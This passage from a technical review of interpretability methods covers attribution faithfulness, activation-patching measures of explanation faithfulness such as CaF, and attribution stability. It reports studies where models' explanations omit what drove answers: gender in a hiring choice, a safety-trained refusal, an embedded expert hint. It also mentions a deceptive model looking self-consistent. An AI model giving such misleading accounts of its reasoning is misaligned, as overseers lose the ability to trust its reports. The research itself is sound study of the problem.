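String matching looks for prompt facts that share wording with the target sentence, without using the language model, yet it has by far the largest gap on log-likelihood. Rezaee and colleagues warn of "circular evaluation" when log-likelihood is used to judge methods that also use log-likelihoods, and they prefer entailment. But string matching does not use log-likelihoods, so circularity cannot explain its lead. A biography written from a list of facts repeats their wording, and anyone who knows this can guess which fact a sentence came from. A high score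 therefore shows that a method predicted the effect of removing sentences, which can be done from knowledge of the task without any knowledge of the model.

Another weakness is that the entailment measure makes the judging model choose between "implied" and "contradicted", with no option for a text that doesn't mention the fact. For the methods that need internal access, the researchers selected every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are always positive, so attention should select the whole prompt, and removing the selection should leave no facts. Yet when Gemma-2-9B was the model under study, the target sentence still scored 0.859 after the removal. Gemma is unlikely to have written the right biography without the facts, so the forced choice probably explains the high score.

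The gap is also biased toward large selections. On log-likelihood, selecting the entire prompt gives the maximum gap of 1, although it explains nothing. Comparisons between methods therefore need to include the number of sentences each method selected.

### Which interventions should count

Two papers from 2026 draw different conclusions from problems like these. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that tests based on altering the input are unreliable for large language models. It studies the explanations that models write about their own answers, but several of its points also apply to token scores. A model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. In studies the paper cites, models kept predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word had been removed, or answered questions that lacked the necessary information. A model may also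 refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural.

They extend the criticism to rewritten texts, which may contain hidden patterns that a model can exploit. For example, models tend to prefer text they wrote. The editors and the predictor in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test come from different model families, which makes that bias less likely but does not rule out others.

Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. If an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, perhaps the model never used them. This inference fails when the model has another way to reach the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and later asks for the city. The model might copy "Paris" from the prompt. If someone deletes the word, the model might recall it from training instead, so that the stored fact acts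 like a backup head. The answer then stays the same, even though an attribution that credits the word "Paris" describes the original run correctly.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, keep such tests but make faithfulness relative to them. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

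| observed change − predicted change | ≤ tolerance

Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, so that its response to them is not guesswork.

For the film review, the definition gives a different verdict for each family, if the predicted change is the sum of the removed words' scores:

| Words removed | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by occlusion | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
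|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a tolerance of zero, occlusion agrees with the effect of removing either word alone, and Shapley values agree with the effect of removing both words together. Neither method agrees with all of these removals, so which one is faithful here depends on the interventions being tested.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and the definition suits the 8-billion-parameter model they present, Steerling-8B. Its attribution method is a form of occlusion that replaces one token with a mask symbol and measures the change in the output's logit. The model was trained to restore masked tokens, so its training data included masked text. Like a patching score, the method's score meets the agreement condition by construction for single tokens. Agreement for several tokens masked together would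 still need testing.

Most models in this literature would fail the validity condition under erasure or Gaussian noise. Token replacement comes closer to meeting it, but a patched run still combines activations from two different inputs, which does not happen in training.

Training on masked text does not solve the problem of stored knowledge. A model trained to restore missing words should be especially good at inferring a masked "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower", so "Paris" would get a score near zero. That score is faithful under Madsen and colleagues' definition, because masking the word changes little. But it does not show whether the model used "Paris" when the word was in the prompt.

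## Comparing the causal map of an answer with that of its explanation

Users of language models rarely see token scores and are more likely to ask the model why it gave an answer. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, proposed checking the model's written explanation with activation patching. They make one causal map for the answer and another for the explanation, and use the similarity of the two maps as a measure of faithfulness, called Causal Faithfulness (CaF). They reason that an explanation is unlikely to describe how the model reached its answer if the model drew on quite different parts of the question to write it.

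### Building the two maps

The model answers a question and then explains its answer, with both the question and the answer in the prompt. Yeo and colleagues edit a few tokens of the question so that a different answer becomes correct. In one example, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The edited token is "blue", and the second sentence mentions "red curtains".

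The causal map of an answer comes from running the model on the edited question, restoring one state at a time from the run on the original question, and recording how far the probability of the original answer recovers. Tokens before the edit have identical states in both runs, so the map leaves them out. The result is a matrix, Cₐ, with a row for each remaining token of the question and a column for each layer.

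They make the explanation's matrix, Cₑ, in the same way. Because an explanation has many tokens, they measure how each restored state changes the probability of every one of them and take the mean:

Cₑ(i, l) = (1/M) × sum over j from 1 to M of the effect on explanation token j

Here i is a token of the question, l is a layer, and M is the number of tokens in the explanation. The score is one minus the cosine distance between the matrices, which is their cosine similarity:

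CaF = (Cₐ · Cₑ) / (|Cₐ| × |Cₑ|)

The dot product treats each matrix as one long vector, and |C| is the square root of the sum of C's squared entries. A score of 1 means the maps are proportional, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Yeo and colleagues chose the cosine because it ignores the overall size of the effects, which may differ greatly between a short answer and a long explanation.

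They also report two coarser versions. CaF(T) combines the layers for each token before comparing, and CaF(L) combines the tokens for each layer. An invented example with two tokens and two layers shows how far the versions can differ:

| Token | Answer, layer 1 | Answer, layer 2 | Explanation, layer 1 | Explanation, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "red" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

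CaF is 0.20, because the maps agree in only one cell. CaF(T) is 1.00, because each token has the same total in both maps. CaF(L) is 0.45. By these scores, the explanation is perfectly consistent with the answer in which words mattered, but not in how the model processed them.

### Results for six Gemma-2 models

Yeo and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and a chat version trained to follow instructions. CoS-E contains common-sense questions with five options. E-SNLI contains sentence pairs like the one about curtains, and they excluded pairs labelled neutral. For ComVE, they showed the model a statement that defies common sense, asked it to confirm that this was illogical, and used a sensible version as the edit. They used 100 samples per task and averaged over three random seeds. Scores are multiplied by 100, and each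 cell gives the pretrained model's score first, then the chat model's.

| Task and size | Accuracy | CaF | CaF(T) | CaF(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, 2B | 42, 58 | 13, 25 | 20, 33 | 10, 20 |
| CoS-E, 9B | 58, 76 | 18, 39 | 23, 49 | 9, 35 |
| CoS-E, 27B | 68, 76 | 34, 37 | 43, 45 | 19, 33 |
| e-SNLI, 2B | 59, 64 | 8, 11 | 14, 12 | 5, 8 |
| e-SNLI, 9B | 82, 90 | 26, 41 | 30, 50 | 21, 37 |
| e-SNLI, 27B | 91, 90 | 34, 39 | 42, 40 | 16, 27 |
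| ComVE, 2B | 52, 69 | −6, 44 | −6, 54 | 5, 43 |
| ComVE, 9B | 68, 91 | 24, 40 | 33, 53 | 17, 35 |
| ComVE, 27B | 86, 95 | 39, 51 | 51, 61 | 23, 46 |

The chat model has the higher CaF in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning tends to make explanations more faithful. The gain ranges from 3 points for the 27B model on CoS-E to 50 points for the 2B model on ComVE. The paper reports averages without their spread. If the scores of single questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of an average over 100 questions would be 3 points, as large as the smallest gain.

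The 50-point gain is hard to interpret because the pretrained 2B model was right 52 per cent of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is close to guessing. If the statement hardly influenced the answer, the values in the answer's map are all near zero, but the cosine ignores their size and compares them anyway. A score of −6 would then mean that the model had no stable computation to explain, rather than that it explained a real one unfaithfully.

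CaF seems to rise with accuracy throughout the table. Yeo and colleagues mention this positive relationship, and the correlation is about 0.79 across the 18 combinations of model and task. Models that handle a task well may also explain themselves more faithfully, but a confident model also has larger effects to measure, which alone should make its maps cleaner.

CaF(T) is at least as high as CaF in every row, and CaF(L) is lower in all but one, so answers and explanations agree more about tokens than about layers. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at once changed no score by more than 4 points. Such windows had a large effect in Meng and colleagues' experiments, which restored the separate outputs of MLP layers. Here the patches replace whole states, and at any one token the last state restored overwrites the earlier ones.

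The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were on e-SNLI and ComVE. Plausibility rose with CaF, more strongly on ComVE, but the researchers urge caution because the sample is small. The trend is also across models, and larger and better-trained models do better on both measures, so it doesn't show that a given model's more plausible explanations are more faithful. One of the six rating questions was whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, which a reader can't know from the text.

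### The case against Shapley values and noise

Yeo and colleagues argue that CaF improves on an earlier measure based on Shapley values, because Shapley values require running the model on many input fragments it would never normally see. They checked this on ComVE with the 2B chat model by counting how often each method gave the edited tokens a higher average score than the rest of the statement. Shapley values did so in 12 per cent of cases when the model saw the sensible version, while patching did so in nearly 95 per cent of cases for both versions.

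Much of the 95 per cent follows from how patching works, because in the lowest layers only the edited tokens differ between the two runs. Shapley values measure something else. For example, in the invented statements "She drank a glass of gravel" and "She drank a glass of milk", the edit is the last word, but whether either statement makes sense also depends on "drank". No single word stands out in the sensible statement, so a method that gave "milk" no special importance would not be wrong.

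On the same task, Gaussian noise led the model to give the two possible answers similar probabilities, whereas token replacement swapped their probabilities. Yeo and colleagues take the similar probabilities as a sign that noise had damaged the model's ability to do the task, but a model with that ability fully intact should also give similar probabilities if noise made the statement unreadable. Zhang and Nanda's restoration test on GPT-2 small is better evidence that noise disrupts a mechanism. The comparison on ComVE does show that replacement creates a much clearer contrast than noise.

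### How noise lowers a cosine

Comparing the two 9B models on a CoS-E example, Yeo and colleagues describe the pretrained model's explanation map as noisy and say that this gives it a lower faithfulness score. They also call the pretrained 2B model unfaithful on ComVE because its explanation map is noisy. In both cases, they treat the noise as part of the evidence about faithfulness. It could also be a measurement defect, because noise lowers cosine similarity even when the underlying maps are identical.

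Suppose both maps contain the same signal s, and each adds its own independent noise:

Cₐ = s + n₁ and Cₑ = s + n₂

In a large matrix, the noise terms are nearly unrelated to the signal and to each other, so the product Cₐ · Cₑ is about |s|². Each map's squared length, however, includes its noise and is about |s|² + |n|². The expected score is therefore approximately

|s|² / (|s|² + |n|²)

When both maps contain noise as strong as the signal, the score is 0.5. If only the explanation's map is noisy, the score is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71.

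| Strength of noise relative to signal | Both maps noisy | Only the explanation's map noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

On CoS-E, the pretrained 9B model averaged 0.18 and the chat model 0.39. Identical maps would produce these scores if the noise in each map were about 2.1 times as strong as the signal for the pretrained model and 1.25 times for the chat model. The scores alone therefore can't rule out identical maps, though nothing suggests that the maps were identical.

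For a fixed question, edit and explanation, patching gives the same numbers every time, so "noise" here means the part of the map that would change if the model had worded its explanation differently or the researchers had chosen another edit. They could estimate it by repeating the measurement with those changes. If the answer's maps from two edits have a cosine of 0.8, and the maps of two explanations of the same answer have a cosine of 0.3, then even an answer and explanation with identical underlying maps could reach a cosine of only about √(0.8 × 0.3), or 0.49. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.18 by 0.49 gives an underlying similarity of about 0.37. This correction comes from psychological testing, where researchers use it to compare unreliable questionnaires. It assumes that the repeats vary everything that counts as noise.

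### Possible sources of the noise

One source is random wording. Yeo and colleagues sampled both answers and explanations at a temperature of 1.0, so the model often picked a token other than the most probable one. They limited the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, but this still allows quite different explanations of the same answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, studied how much an explanation's wording affects this comparison. They sampled five explanations for each answer from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used LIME's linear fit to score the prompt's tokens for the answer and for each explanation, then compared the scores. On common-sense questions, the 8B model's cosine similarity averaged 0.077 for the worst of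 the five explanations and 0.087 for the best. Spearman's rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst and 0.32 for the best.

They prefer rank correlation because it separates good explanations from bad ones. But rank correlation gives the order of unimportant tokens as much weight as the order of important ones, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores. For example, the invented scores (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a cosine above 0.99 but a rank correlation of 0.2. The wide range of rank correlations may therefore come largely from tokens that hardly matter. Random rankings of about 75 tokens would produce a similar gap between the best and worst of five. The steady cosine suggests that rewording rarely changes which tokens score highest, at least with this method, so random wording may not be the main source of noise in CaF either.

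Averaging over the explanation could matter more. Most of its words serve grammar or follow from the words before them, and only a few describe what decided the answer. Suppose 3 words in a 40-word explanation depend on the edited token, with effects of 0.4 each, totaling 1.2. The other 37 words each have an unrelated effect of 0.03. If these unrelated effects fall in different places in the map, their combined strength is only about 0.03 × √37, or 0.18. If they all fall in the same place, perhaps because every word depends slightly on the topic of the question, they add up to 1.11, nearly as much as the 1.2 from the other three words. Averaging over a longer explanation would not remove this shared effect. Mapping only the words that state a reason would avoid the problem, but someone would have to choose those words.

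Both maps also depend on the edit. For CoS-E, the researchers picked the most plausible alternative answer and rewrote the annotated key words by hand to fit it. A different alternative might involve other parts of the question. Using the same edit for both maps makes them comparable, but patching favours the edited tokens in both, which gives the maps a similarity unrelated to faithfulness. The edit can therefore raise the score as well as lower it.

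The prompts also differed, with three worked examples before each question for the pretrained models and none for the chat models. A pretrained model can imitate the phrasing of those examples, which makes its explanation depend less on the question. The map doesn't show the explanation's dependence on the examples, because they come before the edit. The gap between pretrained and chat models therefore reflects both training and the prompt, and running the chat models with the same three examples would help separate the two effects.

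### Reading the score in both directions

A high CaF does not show that the explanation is true, because the calculation uses the probabilities of the explanation's tokens, not their meaning. In the curtains example, the true explanation "red and blue are different colours" and the false one "red curtains are always newer than blue ones" both depend on the colour words, so their maps could be very similar, and both could resemble the answer's map.

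Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that agreement between the inputs that influence an answer and those that influence its explanation amounts to self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A deceptive model could look consistent from outside, and a model could use the same parameters to produce contradictory answers. Yeo and colleagues accept that no existing test can establish complete faithfulness, but argue that comparing layers as well as tokens comes closer because it accounts for how the model processes each word.

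Agreement at that level of detail is probably unnecessary. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the pathways for answers and explanations may not share parameters, and that nobody knows how much they may differ before an explanation stops being faithful. The model answers by choosing between "entailment" and "contradiction", but to explain its choice it has to name the curtains, form a sentence and perhaps say why the other answer is wrong. It also has its own answer in the prompt when it explains, so it may need the question less.

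The architecture also makes the two maps differ. Restoring the state at the final position after the last layer always fully recovers the answer, so the answer's map has a large value there if it extends to the last token before the answer. Once the model is writing an explanation, that position is no longer final, and for nearly all of the explanation's tokens the final position lies outside the map. The maps would then disagree in the late layers even for an ideal explanation, which might be part of the reason CaF(L) is usually the lowest of the three scores.

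### CC-SHAP and the inserted-word test

Yeo and colleagues set out to improve on CC-SHAP, an earlier measure by Parcalabescu and Frank. CC-SHAP calculates a Shapley value for every input token, first for the answer and then for each token of the explanation. It combines the explanation's values into one set and measures how closely that set agrees with the answer's. It gives values for tokens but not for layers, and it needs no edited question, although estimating the values means masking many parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to 11 open models on five tasks and found that chat models were more self-consistent than their base versions. They could neither detect nor rule out an effect of model size.

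CC-SHAP and CaF often give conflicting results for the same model. In Yeo and colleagues' results, the pretrained 2B model on ComVE scores 82 on CC-SHAP and −6 on CaF. On CoS-E, the 27B chat model has the lowest CC-SHAP score in the table, 15, but an above-average CaF score of 37. Across the 18 combinations, the two measures have a correlation of only about 0.18. They cannot both be good measures of the same property, but the disagreement does not show which one is flawed.

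*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced the inserted-word test, which works on the text itself. The experimenter inserts a word that changes the model's answer and checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. If it doesn't, the explanation counts as unfaithful. In the paper, an editor model trained to find such words exposed unfaithful explanations in up to 46 per cent of cases on CoS-E. Combining the editor with randomly chosen words raised the highest total to 59 per cent.

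Yeo and colleagues used the random version, which inserts an adjective or adverb. An explanation can easily pass this test for the wrong reasons. If no inserted word changes the answer, the explanation counts as faithful by default. This happened in 10 to 70 per cent of cases for the chat models, but it shows only that the answer is robust. A model that always repeats the whole question in its explanation would also pass. A faithful explanation can also fail, because an inserted word may change the answer by drawing the model's attention to something else in the question, and the explanation may correctly mention that instead of the inserted word.

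### Comparing stated causes with measured ones

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts an explanation cites as influences on an answer with the concepts that change the answer. The team uses GPT-4o to find the concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age or gender, and to rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then measure two quantities for each concept.

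The causal effect of a concept is the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without a change to that concept, averaged over the alternative versions. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two effects across its concepts. It is high if the model mostly mentions the concepts that affect its answers and omits the others.

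In the researchers' opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders it still chose the woman in 70 per cent. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender. A causal map of the answer could show that the model used the gender words, but finding that the explanations omit gender requires reading them.

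The main experiments used three commercial models from 2023 and 2024, with 30 questions per dataset and 50 responses to each version of a question. One dataset tests for social bias, and the other contains medical exam questions about patients. Because there were few questions and concepts, the researchers used a Bayesian model that shares information between similar ones. The brackets give 90 per cent credible intervals.

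| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models reliably. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous, but when the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the models decline when such details are present, and that the explanations hide this.

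The method shares some weaknesses with CaF. For Claude, all three concepts in the bake-sale question had the same rounded causal effect, 0.03, so there was almost no variation to correlate. The question's score of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, must come from differences lost in rounding or from information shared with other questions. A correlation, like a cosine, also ignores the overall size of the effects. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when rewriting questions and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. They had the models reason before answering, so their scores concern a different kind of explanation from those CaF compares.

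### Tests with a known cause

All these measures would be easier to judge on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create some by giving two copies of a model different false facts. For example, they might teach one copy that Berlin is the capital of France and the other that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

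They tested seven measures on four tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Only one, which rewords part of the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, scored above 50 per cent for both models on every task. It did better than chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight cases, and no measure did so on the multi-step reasoning questions. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP scored the faithful one higher in 55 and 54 per cent of the fact-checking pairs, and in 35 per cent of the analogy pairs for Qwen and 90 per cent for Gemma. The inserted-word test scored zero everywhere, but this overstates its weakness because the test gives only a pass or a fail and a tie counts as a failure.

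The ground truth is also imperfect. Zaman and Srivastava inserted the false facts mainly through the prompt, then checked whether each copy of the model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. On the analogy task, this happened less than half the time, so the extreme results there may reflect failed edits. They did not test CaF, and the poor results of its main rival are not evidence that CaF would do better.

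Patching can also test a specific prediction. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju (2026) patched the reasoning steps that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written before its answer. The answer each patch should produce was known in advance. The predicted change occurred for 76.9 per cent of steps, compared with 11.3 per cent for patches at random positions. Editing the text of the steps produced the predicted change in 88.2 per cent of cases, and Bhupatiraju concludes that text-based tests overstate faithfulness. But patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded only 83 per cent of the time, so the limits of patching could explain roughly half of the gap between patching the steps and editing their text.

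Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a known cause to the input and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. A model might still use the hint internally while writing an explanation that omits it.

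To test whether the answer's computation feeds the explanation, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. CaF does not test this link, because it patches the two outputs separately and compares the results. Copying the activations moved the explanation's output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. Activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever hint they carried.

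Eftekharizadeh also looked for a direction in the model's states that encoded which option the expert had named. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this direction predicted the relevant differences between states with an R² of about 0.95, and erasing it affected the explanation more than erasing a random direction did. However, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A fourth model passed the planned test on one measure, but there the intervention was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as its controls. Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that the tests did not establish a link, since the hint could influence the explanation by another route.

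CaF needs a comparable control because some of the similarity between its maps comes from the shared edit. Researchers could give the model the same question and answer, have it write something other than an explanation, such as a summary of the question, and compare that text's map with the answer's. An explanation's score of 0.39 would be weak evidence of faithfulness if the summary scored 0.35, but if the summary scored 0.05, it would show that the model relies on the question in a similar way when it answers and when it explains.

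## When instability is evidence of unfaithfulness

An attribution may change with a new draw of noise, a resampled dataset or a reworded prompt. Stability and faithfulness are separate properties, so whether the change indicates unfaithfulness depends on its cause.

### Neither property implies the other

A constant attribution, such as one that always credits the first token, is stable but uninformative. The reverse case is less obvious. Consider a model with one input:

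f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so the function is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. But its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11, and moving x by about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other. The gradient is exact at every point, so its instability is not a calculation error.

Whether the gradient is also faithful depends on the size of the change it has to predict. At x = 0, where the gradient is 11, it compares with a fixed score of 1 as follows:

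| Reduction in x | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The unstable attribution is right about tiny changes and badly wrong about large ones, while the opposite is true of the stable one. Which attribution is more faithful therefore depends on the choice of interventions, a dependence that Madsen and colleagues built into their definition of faithfulness.

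### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a separate measure for each property. Let f be the model's output, Φ(x) the vector of attribution scores for input x, and I a random change to the input:

infidelity = E[ ( I · Φ(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

maximum sensitivity = the largest value of |Φ(y) − Φ(x)| over all inputs y within a distance r of x

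Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting changes in the output from the scores. In the example, when x falls by 0.5, infidelity is about 25 for the gradient and 0.00002 for a fixed score of 1. At x = 0, the gradient's maximum sensitivity is 20 for any radius above about 0.003, and the fixed score's is zero.

The attribution that minimises infidelity depends on the input changes I. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient does so when I makes vanishingly small changes to one feature. If I removes one feature at a time, the best attribution amounts to occlusion, and if I removes random groups of features, with suitable weights, the best attribution amounts to Shapley values.

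The two measures are also directly connected, because an attribution that changes much more than the model does around some input must have large infidelity at some nearby point. In the example, the gradient at x = 0 predicts that lowering x by 0.5 will reduce the output by 5.5. At a point about 0.003 away, it predicts that the same step will raise the output by 4.5. The output actually falls by about 0.5 in both cases. Since the predictions differ by 10 and the actual changes are nearly equal, at least one prediction must be wrong by about 5.

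Instability is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness when corrupting the input changes the attribution but not the effects it should predict. This argument doesn't identify which of the two attributions is wrong, and it doesn't apply when the effects also change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction. It links an explanation's stability partly to the model's curvature, but notes that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model.

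### When smoothing makes an attribution more faithful

A common remedy for instability is to average an attribution over slightly altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over copies with added Gaussian noise. Yeh and colleagues give a bound on the infidelity of the smoothed attribution:

smoothed infidelity ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original attribution nearby

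C₁ is small if the effect of changing the input varies little between neighbouring points, relative to the neighbouring attributions' errors in predicting it. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors are in opposite directions and cancel. The bound guarantees an improvement over the neighbourhood's average if C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, C₂ must be below 0.6. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but 1 − 2√C₁ is negative when C₁ is above 0.25, so the bound is usable only below that value.

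The sine example meets the conditions because its gradient is too high at some points and too low at others, so averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood gives about 1. The film-review model, min(1, x₁ + x₂), does not meet them, because when both positive words are present, the gradient is zero at that input and at every nearby point. All the errors therefore have the same sign, and smoothing over a small neighbourhood leaves the scores at zero.

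On image classifiers, smoothing usually lowered both maximum sensitivity and infidelity. For gradients on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On the larger ImageNet photographs, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. The most stable attribution on ImageNet was not the most faithful. An attribution optimised to predict the effect of removing square patches had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33. Its low infidelity is unsurprising, since the test also removed square patches.

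*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the two properties as competing objectives and recommends choosing the balance to suit each task. An invented example shows how they can compete. Suppose the correct scores at two neighbouring inputs are 4 and 0, because the model behaves differently on them. A method chooses scores a and b to minimise

(a − 4)² + (b − 0)² + (a − b)²

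where the last term penalises instability. The solution is a = 2.67 and b = 1.33, so both scores are wrong by 1.33. A heavier penalty would push both towards 2.

The two results are compatible because smoothing removes real variation as well as errors. Smoothing makes an attribution more faithful if most of the variation comes from errors that cancel, and less faithful if the model responds differently to the neighbouring inputs. Even in the sine example, the smoothed score of 1 is worse than the gradient at predicting the effect of very small changes.

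Changing the model can also improve both measures. When Yeh and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, the gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. But these attributions are for a different model, so they do not explain the original model's answers any better.

### Scaling the change in an attribution

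Maximum sensitivity counts every change in an attribution against it, even if the model's computation also changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore divide the change in an attribution by the change in something else. They use small alterations that leave the predicted label unchanged and take the largest ratio:

relative instability = size of the percentage change in the attribution / size of the change in the reference quantity

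The reference quantity can be the input, the model's internal representation or its output logits. The change is measured as a percentage for the input and the representation, but as a plain difference for the logits. A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.

Suppose a 1 per cent change in the input changes the attribution by 50 per cent and the model's internal representation by 40 per cent. The attribution looks very unstable compared with the input, because it changed 50 times as much. But it changed about as much as the representation did, with a ratio of only 1.25.

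Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that separates points on two circles. Some altered points keep their predicted class even though their internal representations are close to those of the other class. An attribution that stayed the same for all these points would not reflect the difference in their representations.

They also tested seven methods, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. For each dataset, they altered 100 test points 50 times each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to the internal representation, by an average of 12.7 per cent.

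These ratios have no natural threshold, because nobody knows how much an attribution should change when a representation changes by 40 per cent. A constant attribution still gets a perfect score of zero. Percentage changes become very large when the original scores are close to zero. A representation may also change in ways that don't affect the answer. The experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks, so they do not show how these measures behave on language models.

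### Five sources of instability

When an attribution changes, the possible causes have different implications for faithfulness:

| Source | What it implies about faithfulness | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws in the corruption | One score is imprecise, but the average over draws may be accurate | Use more draws |
| Error in an approximate estimator | Some scores differ from the effects they estimate | Compute the exact effects |
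| Real differences between inputs | The individual scores may be faithful even if their average describes no input | Analyse subgroups |
| Sensitivity of the model | A faithful attribution should change too | Compare with the change in the output |
| Several explanations that fit equally well | Each may reproduce the behaviour, but the evidence does not single one out as the mechanism | Find interventions on which the explanations disagree |

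An attribution can be unstable for several of these reasons at once, so it helps to hold as much as possible fixed. Repeating exact patching on one prompt with new noise each time isolates the effect of the noise draws. Variation between prompts that remains after many draws must have another source.

### Random draws and the median test

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, show how to compute a confidence interval for an attribution using only a few copies of the input with random noise added. They compute an attribution for each copy and estimate the median score of each feature. Intervals based on means and standard deviations need many copies to be reliable, and a few extreme scores can distort them.

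The median test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that it is continuous. Each draw has an even chance of falling above the median, so the number that do follows the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses. With ten draws, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest has a 97.9 per cent chance of containing the median.

The same reasoning can be used to test whether a feature's median score is above a chosen threshold. If nine of ten scores exceed the threshold, the p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011. If only eight do, it is 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A significant result at that level requires at least five draws, but Gan and colleagues use ten because five leave too many features undecided.

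Averaging the scores inside the interval can also produce a more stable attribution. For RISE, which hides random parts of an image, this cut the average standard deviation under noise from 0.116 to about 0.05 in one image classifier, with only a slight effect on faithfulness for the original image.

The guarantee covers the median under the chosen noise, which may differ from the score for the original input. It also assumes that the noise does not change how the model works. A systematic error would shift the whole interval, and a constant attribution would have an extremely narrow interval. The guarantee applies to one feature at a time, so testing all 480 states for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL could produce around 24 false positives at the 5 per cent level.

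Researchers could apply the same calculation to the ten draws of Gaussian noise in causal tracing. The interval would describe a component's median indirect effect for one prompt under that noise, but it would not show whether the noise was a suitable corruption.

### Estimator error and real differences between inputs

Comparing an approximate method with exact patching on the same inputs shows the method's error, as it did for the circuit scores in GPT-2 small. Drawing more samples does not correct that error.

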